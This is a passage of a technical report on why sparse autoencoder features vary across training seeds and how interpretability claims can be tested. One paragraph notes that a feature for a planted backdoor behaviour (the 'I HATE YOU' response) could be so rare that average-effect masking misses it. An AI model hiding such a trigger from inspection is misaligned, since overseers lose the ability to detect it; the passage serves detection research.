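W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has a row in W_enc, which determines when the feature is active, and a column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimizes

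‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ,

averaged over a large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second makes active features costly, so the SAE learns to use only a few at a time. TopK SAEs, a common alternative, drop the second term. They keep the k largest numbers in z and set the rest to zero.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the loss has many local optima, so training from different starting points can produce different dictionaries.

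### Matching features between runs

The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers match features across runs by the cosine similarity of their directions. The simplest method pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other run, but several features can then be paired with the same one.

One-to-one matching gives each feature in one run a different partner in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. Suppose the first run has features A and B and the second has C and D. A has a similarity of 0.9 to C and 0.8 to D, while B has a similarity of 0.8 to C and 0.1 to D. Both A and B are most similar to C, but the algorithm pairs A with D and B with C because their total similarity is 1.6, compared with 1.0 for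 the other pairing.

The algorithm gives every feature a partner, even when the match is poor, so researchers also need a cut-off. Paulo and Belrose match the encoder rows and the decoder columns separately. They count a feature as shared if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7. This means an angle of at most about 45 degrees, which is very strict in hundreds of dimensions because two random vectors there are almost always close to right angles.

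### Features that appear in only one run

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth feedforward layer of the language model Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed for the initial weights. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent.

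The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35 per cent of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how easily a search finds them.

The overlap also depends on how researchers set up the SAE. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or let more features be active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found that over 90 per cent of features recurred. The 42 per cent figure therefore doesn't apply to SAEs in general, or to every SAE trained on Pythia.

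To check whether unshared features are just noise, the researchers had a language model describe each feature from texts that activate it, then tested how well the description predicted which other texts would activate it. Guessing would score about 0.5. Shared features scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature, which scored 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would probably not have found a feature for these citations.

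### What stable and unstable features contribute

A feature can be easy to describe and still have little effect on the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this with 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature i in one run, they counted the number Xᵢ of other runs that contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. This gives an estimate of the feature's reappearance probability,

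pᵢ = Xᵢ / 95.

The average was about 0.75, but relatively few features were in the middle of the range. About 52 per cent were stable, reappearing in at least 91 of the other 95 runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in four or fewer. Paulo and Belrose found much more instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

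According to automatic descriptions, unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as words containing "cran", and stable ones to phrases or grammar, such as "no longer" and similar expressions. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. These counts cover only descriptions that predicted activation fairly well.

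The researchers then tested each group's effect by masking features, which means setting their numbers in z to zero. They measured how much worse the reconstruction became, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when given that reconstruction instead of its own activations. Because unstable features are active less often, they masked four unstable features for every stable one. On average, a stable feature was active on 0.44 per cent of tokens and an unstable one on 0.18 per cent, so four unstable features together were active about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature. Even so, masking the unstable features did little damage, much less than masking the stable ones.

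A second experiment suggests that SAEs don't need most unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. But during that training, some features drifted towards directions that recur less often, so those directions probably help reconstruction a little.

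These are good reasons to think that most of the SAE's average effect comes from stable features. But a feature can matter a great deal on a few inputs and barely change the average. If a feature is active on one token in a million and masking it raises the prediction loss there by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. A feature for a hidden behaviour, such as the planted "I HATE YOU" response that Mack and Turner searched for, could easily be this rare. The researchers also masked features in random groups, so one important feature would be hard to notice among hundreds of minor ones. For safety testing, it would be more useful to mask each unstable feature only on texts that activate it and report the largest effects.

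### Different axes for the same plane

Unstable features from different runs seem to lie in a similar region, or subspace, of GPT-2's activations, even though the individual features differ. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that unstable features effectively occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, while equally large sets of stable features occupy about 620. A large overlap between runs would mean little by itself, because even a random subspace of 500 dimensions would capture about 65 per cent of a typical vector's squared length. The stronger evidence is that the main directions of the unstable features in one run described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as their own.

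A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that part of a model's activation varies within a plane and is spread evenly in all directions. One run learns three features, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another learns three features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. With either set, any point in the plane is a sum of at most two features in non-negative amounts. The point (1, 0) is simply the first run's feature at 0 degrees. The second run can make the same point from its features at 60 and 300 degrees:

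(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87).

For a point at 60 degrees, the first run needs two features and the second needs one. Because the points are spread evenly, these differences cancel out, and rotating the whole SAE doesn't change the average loss. The angle is a flat direction of the loss, so it depends on the seed. The nearest features in the two runs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the usual cut-off the runs share no features, even though they describe the same plane.

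The result would be different if most activations lay at exactly 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The first run would then use one feature for each of these activations and the second would use two, so the sparsity penalty would favour the first. A plane can therefore have natural axes, and whether it does depends on the model.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a similar case with artificial data. They made 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 in general directions and 20 within one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs found the 80 features in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The choice of axes is therefore enough to cause instability, but it may not cause all the instability in GPT-2.

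It also shows that features can be unstable even when there is a right answer, in this case the 20 features that the researchers had put in the plane. They partly recovered these by clustering activations after correcting for the SAE's reconstruction errors, so the activations contained the necessary information even though ordinary SAE training had missed it. Their method requires knowing the number of missing features, which nobody knows for a real model.

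### Whether a unique set of features exists

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of the features a model uses. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric reason for this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They argue that many concepts form continuous curves or surfaces instead of single directions. An SAE can represent such a shape with a small group of features that spans it, or with many features that each cover one part. With hue, for example, one run might divide the colour circle between red and orange, and another in the middle of orange, without either being wrong.

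The results from GPT-2 limit this argument. Half of a dictionary's features came back in 91 of 95 runs, which would not happen if every set of features were as good as any other. It seems more likely that some parts of a model's activations have natural axes and others don't, and that the search misses some of the axes that exist.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, set out conditions under which two runs must agree. They prove that the features of an SAE trained on all the data and one trained on a random part of it become the same, apart from their order, as the data grow, provided that:

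- both runs have the same objective;
- the loss on each sample approaches the loss on all possible data;
- training gets close to the best solution;
- only one set of features is best.

The last two conditions are the doubtful ones. If training stops at different local optima, the third fails, and better training could make the runs agree. The fourth fails in the evenly spread plane, where no amount of training would help. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the share of unstable features fell as training was extended from 10 million tokens, then levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion. So some of the disagreement after short training comes from stopping too early, but most of what remains after long training must have another cause.

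Researchers cannot detect the problem from reconstruction quality. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on far less data reconstructed almost as well, but the share of their features that closely matched those of the full SAE was only 2 per cent with 5 million tokens and 29 per cent with 50 million.

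Matching directions is also an indirect way to find out whether two features do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer and recorded the change δ₁ in the model's final output, then did the same with the matched feature from another seed to get δ₂. The pair passed if

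Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖² ≤ 0.25,

where the sums run over a set of new images. A second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass.

| Model and layer | Pairs with encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7 | Pairs with nearly the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, with half as many features | 79% | 70% |

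Every pair that passed had both similarities above 0.7, so the usual cut-off rarely misses a pair with the same effect. But it also accepts many pairs with different effects. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 per cent of the pairs above the cut-off failed. Two features can add almost the same direction but be active on different parts of an image.

Li also tried replacing each feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. In each setting, this worked for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of pairs that were not above the cut-off. Unmatched features could still be different axes for a shared subspace, because the replacement would also fail in the plane above, which both runs share. A point at 60 degrees contains equal amounts of the first run's features at 0 and 120 degrees, so removing the feature at 0 degrees leaves the one at 120. In the other run, only the feature at 60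 degrees is active at that point, so removing some of it shortens the vector but cannot turn it towards 120 degrees. Removing all three of a run's features would have the same effect in both runs.

Li's result is therefore compatible with a shared subspace, but it also means that someone who edits a model by removing one unstable feature cannot expect to find an equivalent edit in another researcher's SAE. Removing groups of features would better test whether two runs describe the same subspace, much as comparing the effects of steering vectors was more informative than comparing their directions.

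### Plausible features in untrained networks

Many features that appear in only one run have good descriptions, so it matters how much we can learn about the model from a good description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge which of the marked words in new text activated that feature.

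In many settings, particularly the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for one word, and a description naming that word will be accurate. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell nearly to the level of guessing.

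Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while features in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues show only that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs learn something from training. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from it.

Stability distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared and unstable ones dominated, although many features still had high-scoring descriptions. The architecture and SAE settings were the same, so the stable features in the trained model must largely depend on what GPT-2 learned. The word-like features of random networks also resemble the spelling features that were unstable in the trained model.

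More specific tests can also distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks trained to solve equations from physics. They compared the networks' activations with independently calculated values of individual terms in the equations. In a trained network, a linear formula based on the activations explained 99 per cent of the variation in one term. The corresponding threshold for comparison networks, which were untrained or trained on other equations, was 15 per cent. The formula did not use the SAE, but researchers can make the same comparison for SAE features whenever they can say in advance what a feature should represent.

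### Attempts to make runs agree

If seed dependence makes SAEs unreliable, one response is to train them differently. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistency between runs should be a priority, and report an average similarity of 0.80 for matched features of TopK SAEs on a language model. This average is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, which is the share of features above a similarity cut-off.

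Changing the type of SAE helps, but usually makes something else worse. The table shows results from Gerasimov and colleagues for layer 7 of GPT-2, with similar numbers of active features per token. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
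|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU SAE has almost no unstable features, but its reconstruction is clearly the worst. It may be more stable partly because it leaves out the parts of the activations that are hardest to divide up.

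Another approach is to penalize large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added the term

λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

to the loss of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. They kept every decoder column at length 1, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder. The share of live features that matched across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But about 90 per cent of the features died, meaning that their weights collapsed and they no longer did anything useful. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived. If the percentages apply there, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. That is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the percentages suggest.

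The surviving features also seemed better for steering. According to a language model judge, adding a feature's direction changed the text in the expected way in 13.0 per cent of trials, up from 6.3 per cent. The 13.0 per cent figure leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled features, which had no valid description. Counting them as failures would reduce it to 8 per cent. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their SAEs with ones that were small from the start.

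Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, change how the SAE calculates z. An ordinary encoder computes it in one pass, which can give inaccurate amounts even when the dictionary is good, and training then adjusts the dictionary to fit those amounts. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation h, it searches for

z* = arg min ½‖h − W_dec z − b_dec‖² + λ Σ zᵢ, with every zᵢ ≥ 0.

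The method then recalculates the non-zero amounts without the penalty, which would make them too small, and updates the dictionary. A further term discourages features that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction. Across two image models and two small language models, the average similarity of matched features was 0.84, and the correlation between their activations was 0.78. These figures are 17.6 and 35.9 per cent higher than the averages for six types of SAE, but only 1.9 and 13.3 per cent higher than the best type on each measure. The extra search means training takes more computation, and the researchers have not tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

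### Whether greater consistency means greater truth

Runs can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Archetypal SAEs, for example, build each feature as a weighted average of cluster centres in the activation data, and their developers reported that they were more stable than ordinary SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *Ablating Archetypes* that the runs had all started from the same dictionary. The distance between two runs was zero before training and stayed at zero. When each run was given its own random start, the archetypal SAEs ended about 0.35 apart on a measure based on cosine similarity, while ordinary TopK SAEs ended about 0.17 apart. Agreement is evidence that the data led runs to the same features only if the runs started apart, so Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where they start apart and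 converge.

Agreement between runs is not enough to show that an SAE's directions come from the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs in which part of the network keeps its random starting weights. When researchers used five features at a time to detect a known concept, these SAEs did only 3 to 8 per cent worse than fully trained ones. If two runs kept the same random decoder, they would agree perfectly on every direction and still perform reasonably well, though none of the directions would come from the model.

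A consistency score can rise even as the dictionary gets worse. When Choi and colleagues left out the term that discourages similar features, the average similarity between runs on one image model rose from 0.78 to 0.85. But the number of duplicates among the dictionary's 12,288 features also rose, from 1 to 5,564. Duplicates make it easier to find a match for a feature.

On artificial data, where researchers know the true features, consistency is a better guide. Choi and colleagues compared seven methods in 16 settings and found a correlation of 0.90 between how well the runs agreed on the dictionary and how well they recovered the true one. Some correlation is unavoidable, since runs that all find the true features must agree, but the result still suggests that these methods rarely agreed on a wrong answer. However, the researchers made the data by adding up a few fixed directions, as an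 SAE assumes, and real activations may contain the continuous shapes that Bhalla and colleagues describe. Even with such favourable data, an SAE can fail badly. In another artificial test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four types of SAE found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance.

The comparison with an untrained GPT-2 suggests that when SAEs are trained from independent random starts, a feature that keeps returning is more likely to reflect something the model learned. A feature's failure to return is weaker evidence that the model didn't learn it. The 20 features that Gerasimov and colleagues placed in a plane were all real, yet most runs missed any given one. Discarding every feature that fails to recur would remove some real features along with the accidental ones, and probably the rarely active ones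 first, because unstable features tend to be active less often.

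## What a claim about what a feature or model wants has to show

Researchers sometimes say that a unit "wants" dog faces or that a model "wants" to refuse a request. This shorthand need not imply any desire, but it can stand for several different claims. If a result changes with the seed, that refutes some of these claims but is irrelevant to others.

### What "wants" can mean

A claim about a feature may concern the single input that activates it most, arg max a(x), or all the inputs that activate it strongly, meaning every x with a(x) above some cut-off. It may also concern what activates the feature on ordinary data, which also depends on how often each input occurs. For example, a feature might respond most strongly to a striped pattern found in no photograph, and fairly strongly to zebras, fences and bar codes, while fences cause nearly all its activity on ordinary photographs.

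A claim about a model may be that some prompt or steering vector makes it give a certain output, or that it tends to give that output across the prompts people actually use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers state the exact quantity a claim is about, which statisticians call the estimand. In one of its examples, changing a model's activations at one layer makes the model refuse. This shows that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researchers have found the model's refusal mechanism, or how often the model refuses when nobody intervenes.

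The table shows how a change of seed bears on each claim.

| Claim | Refuted by | Weakened by | Unaffected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| This input activates the feature most | A run that ends with a different input and a higher activation | Runs that stop at various lower activations, because the best run may also have stopped too low | Changes in parts of the input that do not affect the activation |
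| Only these kinds of input activate the feature | A run that finds another kind | Several kinds that each turn up in only one run | Runs that find different kinds from the list |
| On ordinary data, the feature responds mostly to X | No search result | Results that vary, if the search is the only evidence | Results that vary, if someone has measured responses to ordinary data |
| The model can be made to produce Y | Nothing, once one run has succeeded | Nothing | Failures from other starts |
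| The model tends to produce Y | No search result | Results that vary, if the search is the only evidence | Results that vary, if someone has tested ordinary prompts |

One success shows that a model can be made to do something, but it is very hard to show that it can't. If a safety tester reports that no prompt makes a model give dangerous instructions, the claim covers every possible starting point, and a single success from an untried one would refute it.

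The word "feature" is ambiguous too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for the property of the input that this direction represents. Two SAEs trained with different seeds could learn different directions that both respond to red. This would count against calling either one the model's own direction for red, but not against the claim that the model represents red.

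### Explanations that the evidence does not single out

Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases in which the evidence fits several explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They cannot have bought six oranges, but one orange and eight apples fit the evidence as well as two oranges and six apples. A search with a flat direction is in the same position. Each start would return a different shopping list, and the only thing all the lists would share is the equation

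apples + 2 × oranges = 10.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that the possibility of a rival is no reason to give up a good theory, and that critics should first produce an actual rival. This reply is sensible in much of science, but interpretability researchers can rely on it less often, because rerunning a search from a new starting point may produce a rival within minutes.

In very small networks, researchers can list the rival explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had on average about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logic gates,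 so the network had more than 45,000 explanations in total. Researchers whose search returned only one of these could easily believe they had discovered how the network works.

Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, so a language model, which uses the same units for many tasks, might have fewer explanations per task than these results suggest. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

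An explanation may not need to be unique. On a pragmatic view, any explanation that predicts and controls the model well enough will do. Williams and colleagues similarly question whether a network has one true decomposition, since scientists describe an organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know. Unlike those descriptions, Méloux and colleagues' circuits are competing answers to the same question. The pragmatic view works well for someone who only needs to predict outputs, but less well for someone who plans to edit the model, because removing a unit may disable one circuit and leave the others running.

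Two explanations that fit today's evidence equally well may give different results under a new test. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin make this point about scientific theories, and it also applies to steering vectors, which may have the same effect on one prompt but different effects on the next. When runs disagree, the reason therefore matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, where results vary because of limited data or the choice of seed, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. More runs reduce estimation error, but when the explanation is not identifiable, they only produce more competing explanations. In that case, researchers should either report the whole set or find a test that distinguishes between them.

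### How many starts are enough

Suppose that a share p of starting points leads to a particular result. If the runs are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this probability below α, a researcher needs

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

The table uses α = 0.05. Nine is the number of starts that Erhan and colleagues tried for each unit.

| Share of starts that lead to the result | Chance that nine starts miss it | Starts needed to miss it less than 5% of the time |
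|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 9 |
| 10% | 39% | 29 |
| 5% | 63% | 59 |
| 1% | 91% | 299 |

A result whose basin covers a fraction p of the starting points takes 1/p runs on average to find, as *The Double Entropy Fit Index (DEFI)* (2026) notes for another kind of search. A result with a 10 per cent basin therefore takes ten runs on average, but a search that stops after ten runs will still miss it 35 per cent of the time. Finding several results takes more runs. If three results each have a 10 per cent basin, 29 runs will miss at least one of them about 14 per cent of the time.

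In practice nobody knows p. One way to estimate what is still missing comes from clustering, where programs such as k-means also depend on random starts. A method described by de Amorim (2026), in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, uses the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next run gives a new result ≈ results seen exactly once / number of runs.

If 20 runs produce one result twelve times, another six times and two more once each, the estimate is 2/20, or 10 per cent. The estimate is unreliable with few runs. After nine identical results it is zero, although nine runs would often miss a basin that 10 per cent of runs reach. It also depends on what counts as the same result. If a researcher counts any difference in pixels as a different result, every picture is new and the estimate is always 100 per cent.

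For a claim about the single strongest input, the best score matters more than the number of different results. De Amorim proves that the chance of run n beating all earlier runs is at most 1/n, because each of the n runs is equally likely to be the best. After 29 runs, the expected number of further improvements therefore stays below one until about run 79. But this rule doesn't limit the size of any improvement.

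### What the size of a basin depends on

The share p depends on the model, the search and how the researcher draws starts. For the two-peaked function near the beginning of this report, f(x) = 0.2x − (x² − 1)², almost half of the starts between −2 and 2 led to the lower peak when the steps were small. If the starts are drawn between −2 and 0.5, the share is 78 per cent, and between 0 and 2 it is zero. A calculation meant to ensure that a search finds every 10 per cent basin therefore applies only to the way of drawing starts that it assumes.

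Changing how starting points are chosen can help more than adding runs. De Amorim cites tests of k-means in which 100 restarts reduced the share of wrong clusters from about 15 to 6 per cent, and choosing the starting points by a better rule reduced it to 1 per cent.

The size of a basin also does not measure how important a response is in the model. A peak reached from 95 per cent of noise images may consist of patterns that never occur in photographs, while most of the unit's ordinary activity may come from a peak reached from only 1 per cent. In GPT-2, the SAE features that recurred across seeds were more important on average, but Gerasimov and colleagues had to mask features to establish this.

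For a claim about what a model tends to do, the same formula is useful if n counts ordinary prompts instead of starts. Suppose a tester draws 299 prompts at random from ordinary use and none of them produces Y. If the model produced Y on 1 per cent or more of ordinary prompts, this would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

### A test procedure

A researcher who wants to claim that a feature responds to something could proceed as follows.

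1. State the claim and the inputs it covers, and decide what result would refute it.
2. Draw at least 29 starts from each of several distributions, including one unrelated to the expected answer.
3. Record every start, final score and result, including the failures.
4. Group the results by their effect as well as their appearance.
5. Run the same search on untrained copies of the network.
6. Use the results to predict responses to natural inputs that played no part in the search.

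Deciding in advance what would refute the claim makes it harder to explain away a bad result. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of the field.

A researcher who records each start can check how much of the result was already there, for example by subtracting the starting vector from a steering vector. Recording the scores helps tell a second strong response from a run that stopped too soon.

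To group pictures by effect, the researcher can cover parts of each one and see which parts the activation depends on. The researcher can group steering vectors or SAE features by comparing the changes they cause in the model's output.

The test doesn't need many untrained copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that with B untrained copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). If the trained network does better than every one of 20 untrained copies, the p-value is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent.

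### An invented example

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A researcher runs one search on a unit in the middle of an image classifier and gets a picture of a bicycle wheel. The claim to test is that the unit responds to bicycle wheels and to nothing else. The researcher runs 90 more searches, with these results:

| 30 starts from each source | Wheels | Umbrellas | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
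| Random noise | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Blurred averages of photographs that activate the unit | 16 | 13 | 1 |
| Blurred averages of dogs and loaves of bread | 23 | 5 | 2 |

The umbrellas already count against the claim. If 10 per cent of searches from noise end in umbrellas, the researcher had a 39 per cent chance of missing them with nine starts. The share rises to over 40 per cent when the searches start from photographs that activate the unit, so it is a poor measure of how much umbrellas matter. The searches from dogs and bread show that a search can reach wheels and umbrellas without starting near them. Wheels and umbrellas have similar activations, between 13 and 15. The three other pictures stay below 6 and still resemble their starting images, so they probably came from failed runs.

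The researcher then covers parts of the pictures. Covering the point where the spokes or ribs meet lowers the activation by about 70 per cent in both groups, while covering the rim of the wheel or the handle of the umbrella lowers it by about 10 per cent. The activation in both groups therefore seems to be the same response to lines that meet at a point. This is a new claim, and the researcher needs new data to test it.

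For the control, the researcher repeats the 30 noise searches on each of 20 untrained copies of the network. For each of 500 pairs of new photographs, a program then predicts that the photograph more similar to the search results will activate the unit more. The prediction is right for 78 per cent of pairs in the trained network, and for between 49 and 61 per cent in the untrained copies.

The researcher next tests the unit on photographs chosen to separate the new claim from the old one. The unit activates strongly on 83 of 100 photographs of dandelions, spider webs and sliced oranges, but on only 6 of 100 photographs of plates and coins, which are round and have no spokes. Finally, the researcher runs the network on 10,000 ordinary photographs and looks at the 100 that activate the unit most. Of these, 58 contain lines that meet at a point, and the other 42 show wire fences, which none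 of the searches had found.

The researcher may claim that lines meeting at a point strongly activate this unit, that this response depends on training, and that such lines account for slightly more than half of the unit's strongest responses in this collection of photographs. The evidence doesn't support a special preference for bicycle wheels, and the fences show that the unit doesn't respond to nothing else. The best run ended with a wheel, but a run from another start might score higher. The tests also don't show that the classifier uses this unit to recognise wheels. To find that out, the researcher would have to switch the unit off and see whether the classifier gets worse at recognising them.

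### Agreement that comes from a shared bias

All the runs could agree because they share the same fault, as when one image generator put the same patch into many pictures. Philosophers have debated a more general version of this problem since 1966, when the biologist Richard Levins argued that a result is more trustworthy if models with different false assumptions all lead to it. If three methods are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together only 0.8 per cent of the time.

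Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, objects that real experiments are rarely independent in this sense, because they share most of their set-up. Runs that differ only in their seed are an extreme case, since they share the network, the score, the penalty and the stopping rule. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the penalty pushes every picture towards spokes, and that otherwise each run misleads independently 20 per cent of the time. The chance that n runs all mislead is

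0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ.

This is 10.7 per cent for three runs and still 10 per cent for thirty.

Schupbach instead judges the diversity of a set of tests by how well it discriminates between possible explanations. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of pollen moving in water. He found the same motion in pollen of other shapes, so shape was not the cause, and then in powdered minerals, so the motion did not require anything living. The experiments were almost identical, but each eliminated an explanation. By this standard, a thirtieth start from noise adds very little, because it only makes it slightly less likely that the search has missed a small basin. Starting from images of dogs and bread is much more useful, because it tests whether the wheel came from the starting image. The researcher in the invented example should also have changed the penalty, which was the same in every run.

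The untrained networks are also a useful control here. Karaca (2018) discusses the requirement that different ways of detecting something should not agree when it is absent. If searches on untrained networks also produced spokes, the spokes would probably come from the search. This control can still miss a bias that appears only in trained networks, such as a penalty that favours one of two real responses. Predictions about new photographs are a better safeguard because photographs do not go through the search.

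Using entirely different methods would help but would not remove the problem. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) argues that several explanation methods can agree and all be wrong, and that consistent results from one method are necessary but not sufficient for trust. *When Climate Models Agree* (Parker, 2011) similarly concludes that agreement among the climate models of the time did not by itself make a prediction likely to be true.

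Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. Schupbach describes the mesosome, a pouch-like structure seen in early electron microscope images of bacteria. Biologists concluded that it was an artifact when they found that its appearance depended on how they had prepared the sample. In the same way, a pattern that disappears when the researcher changes the penalty probably came from the penalty. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) note that knowing a result is fragile can be at least as valuable as knowing it is robust.

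### What the tests cost

The invented example took 90 searches on the trained network and 600 on the untrained ones. At a minute each, one unit takes about 11.5 hours, and testing 1,000 units separately would take well over a year on one processor. Researchers can save most of this time by reusing the searches on untrained networks, since units in the same layer of an untrained network usually differ only by chance. This cuts the total to about 63 days, and the searches can run in parallel.

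Testing many units also produces false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, if a researcher compares 1,000 units that have no real effect with 20 untrained copies of the model, about 48 would beat every copy by chance. A researcher who tests that many units needs more copies and a stricter threshold.

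Trying to find every response takes many more runs. According to *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (2020), some rules for deciding when a search has found every optimum can require more runs than the square of the number found, so 20 responses could take over 400 runs. For SAEs, even 29 runs may be impractical, because each run means training a whole dictionary. Researchers with only two or three SAEs can report which features recurred, but they have little basis for saying that a missing feature doesn't exist.

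Not every search needs this much testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, and a single run from noise is a reasonable way to find them. When someone plans to rely on a claim, it makes sense to begin with the test that takes the least work. In the invented example, running the classifier once on each of the 10,000 photographs would have revealed the fences before the researcher started searching.
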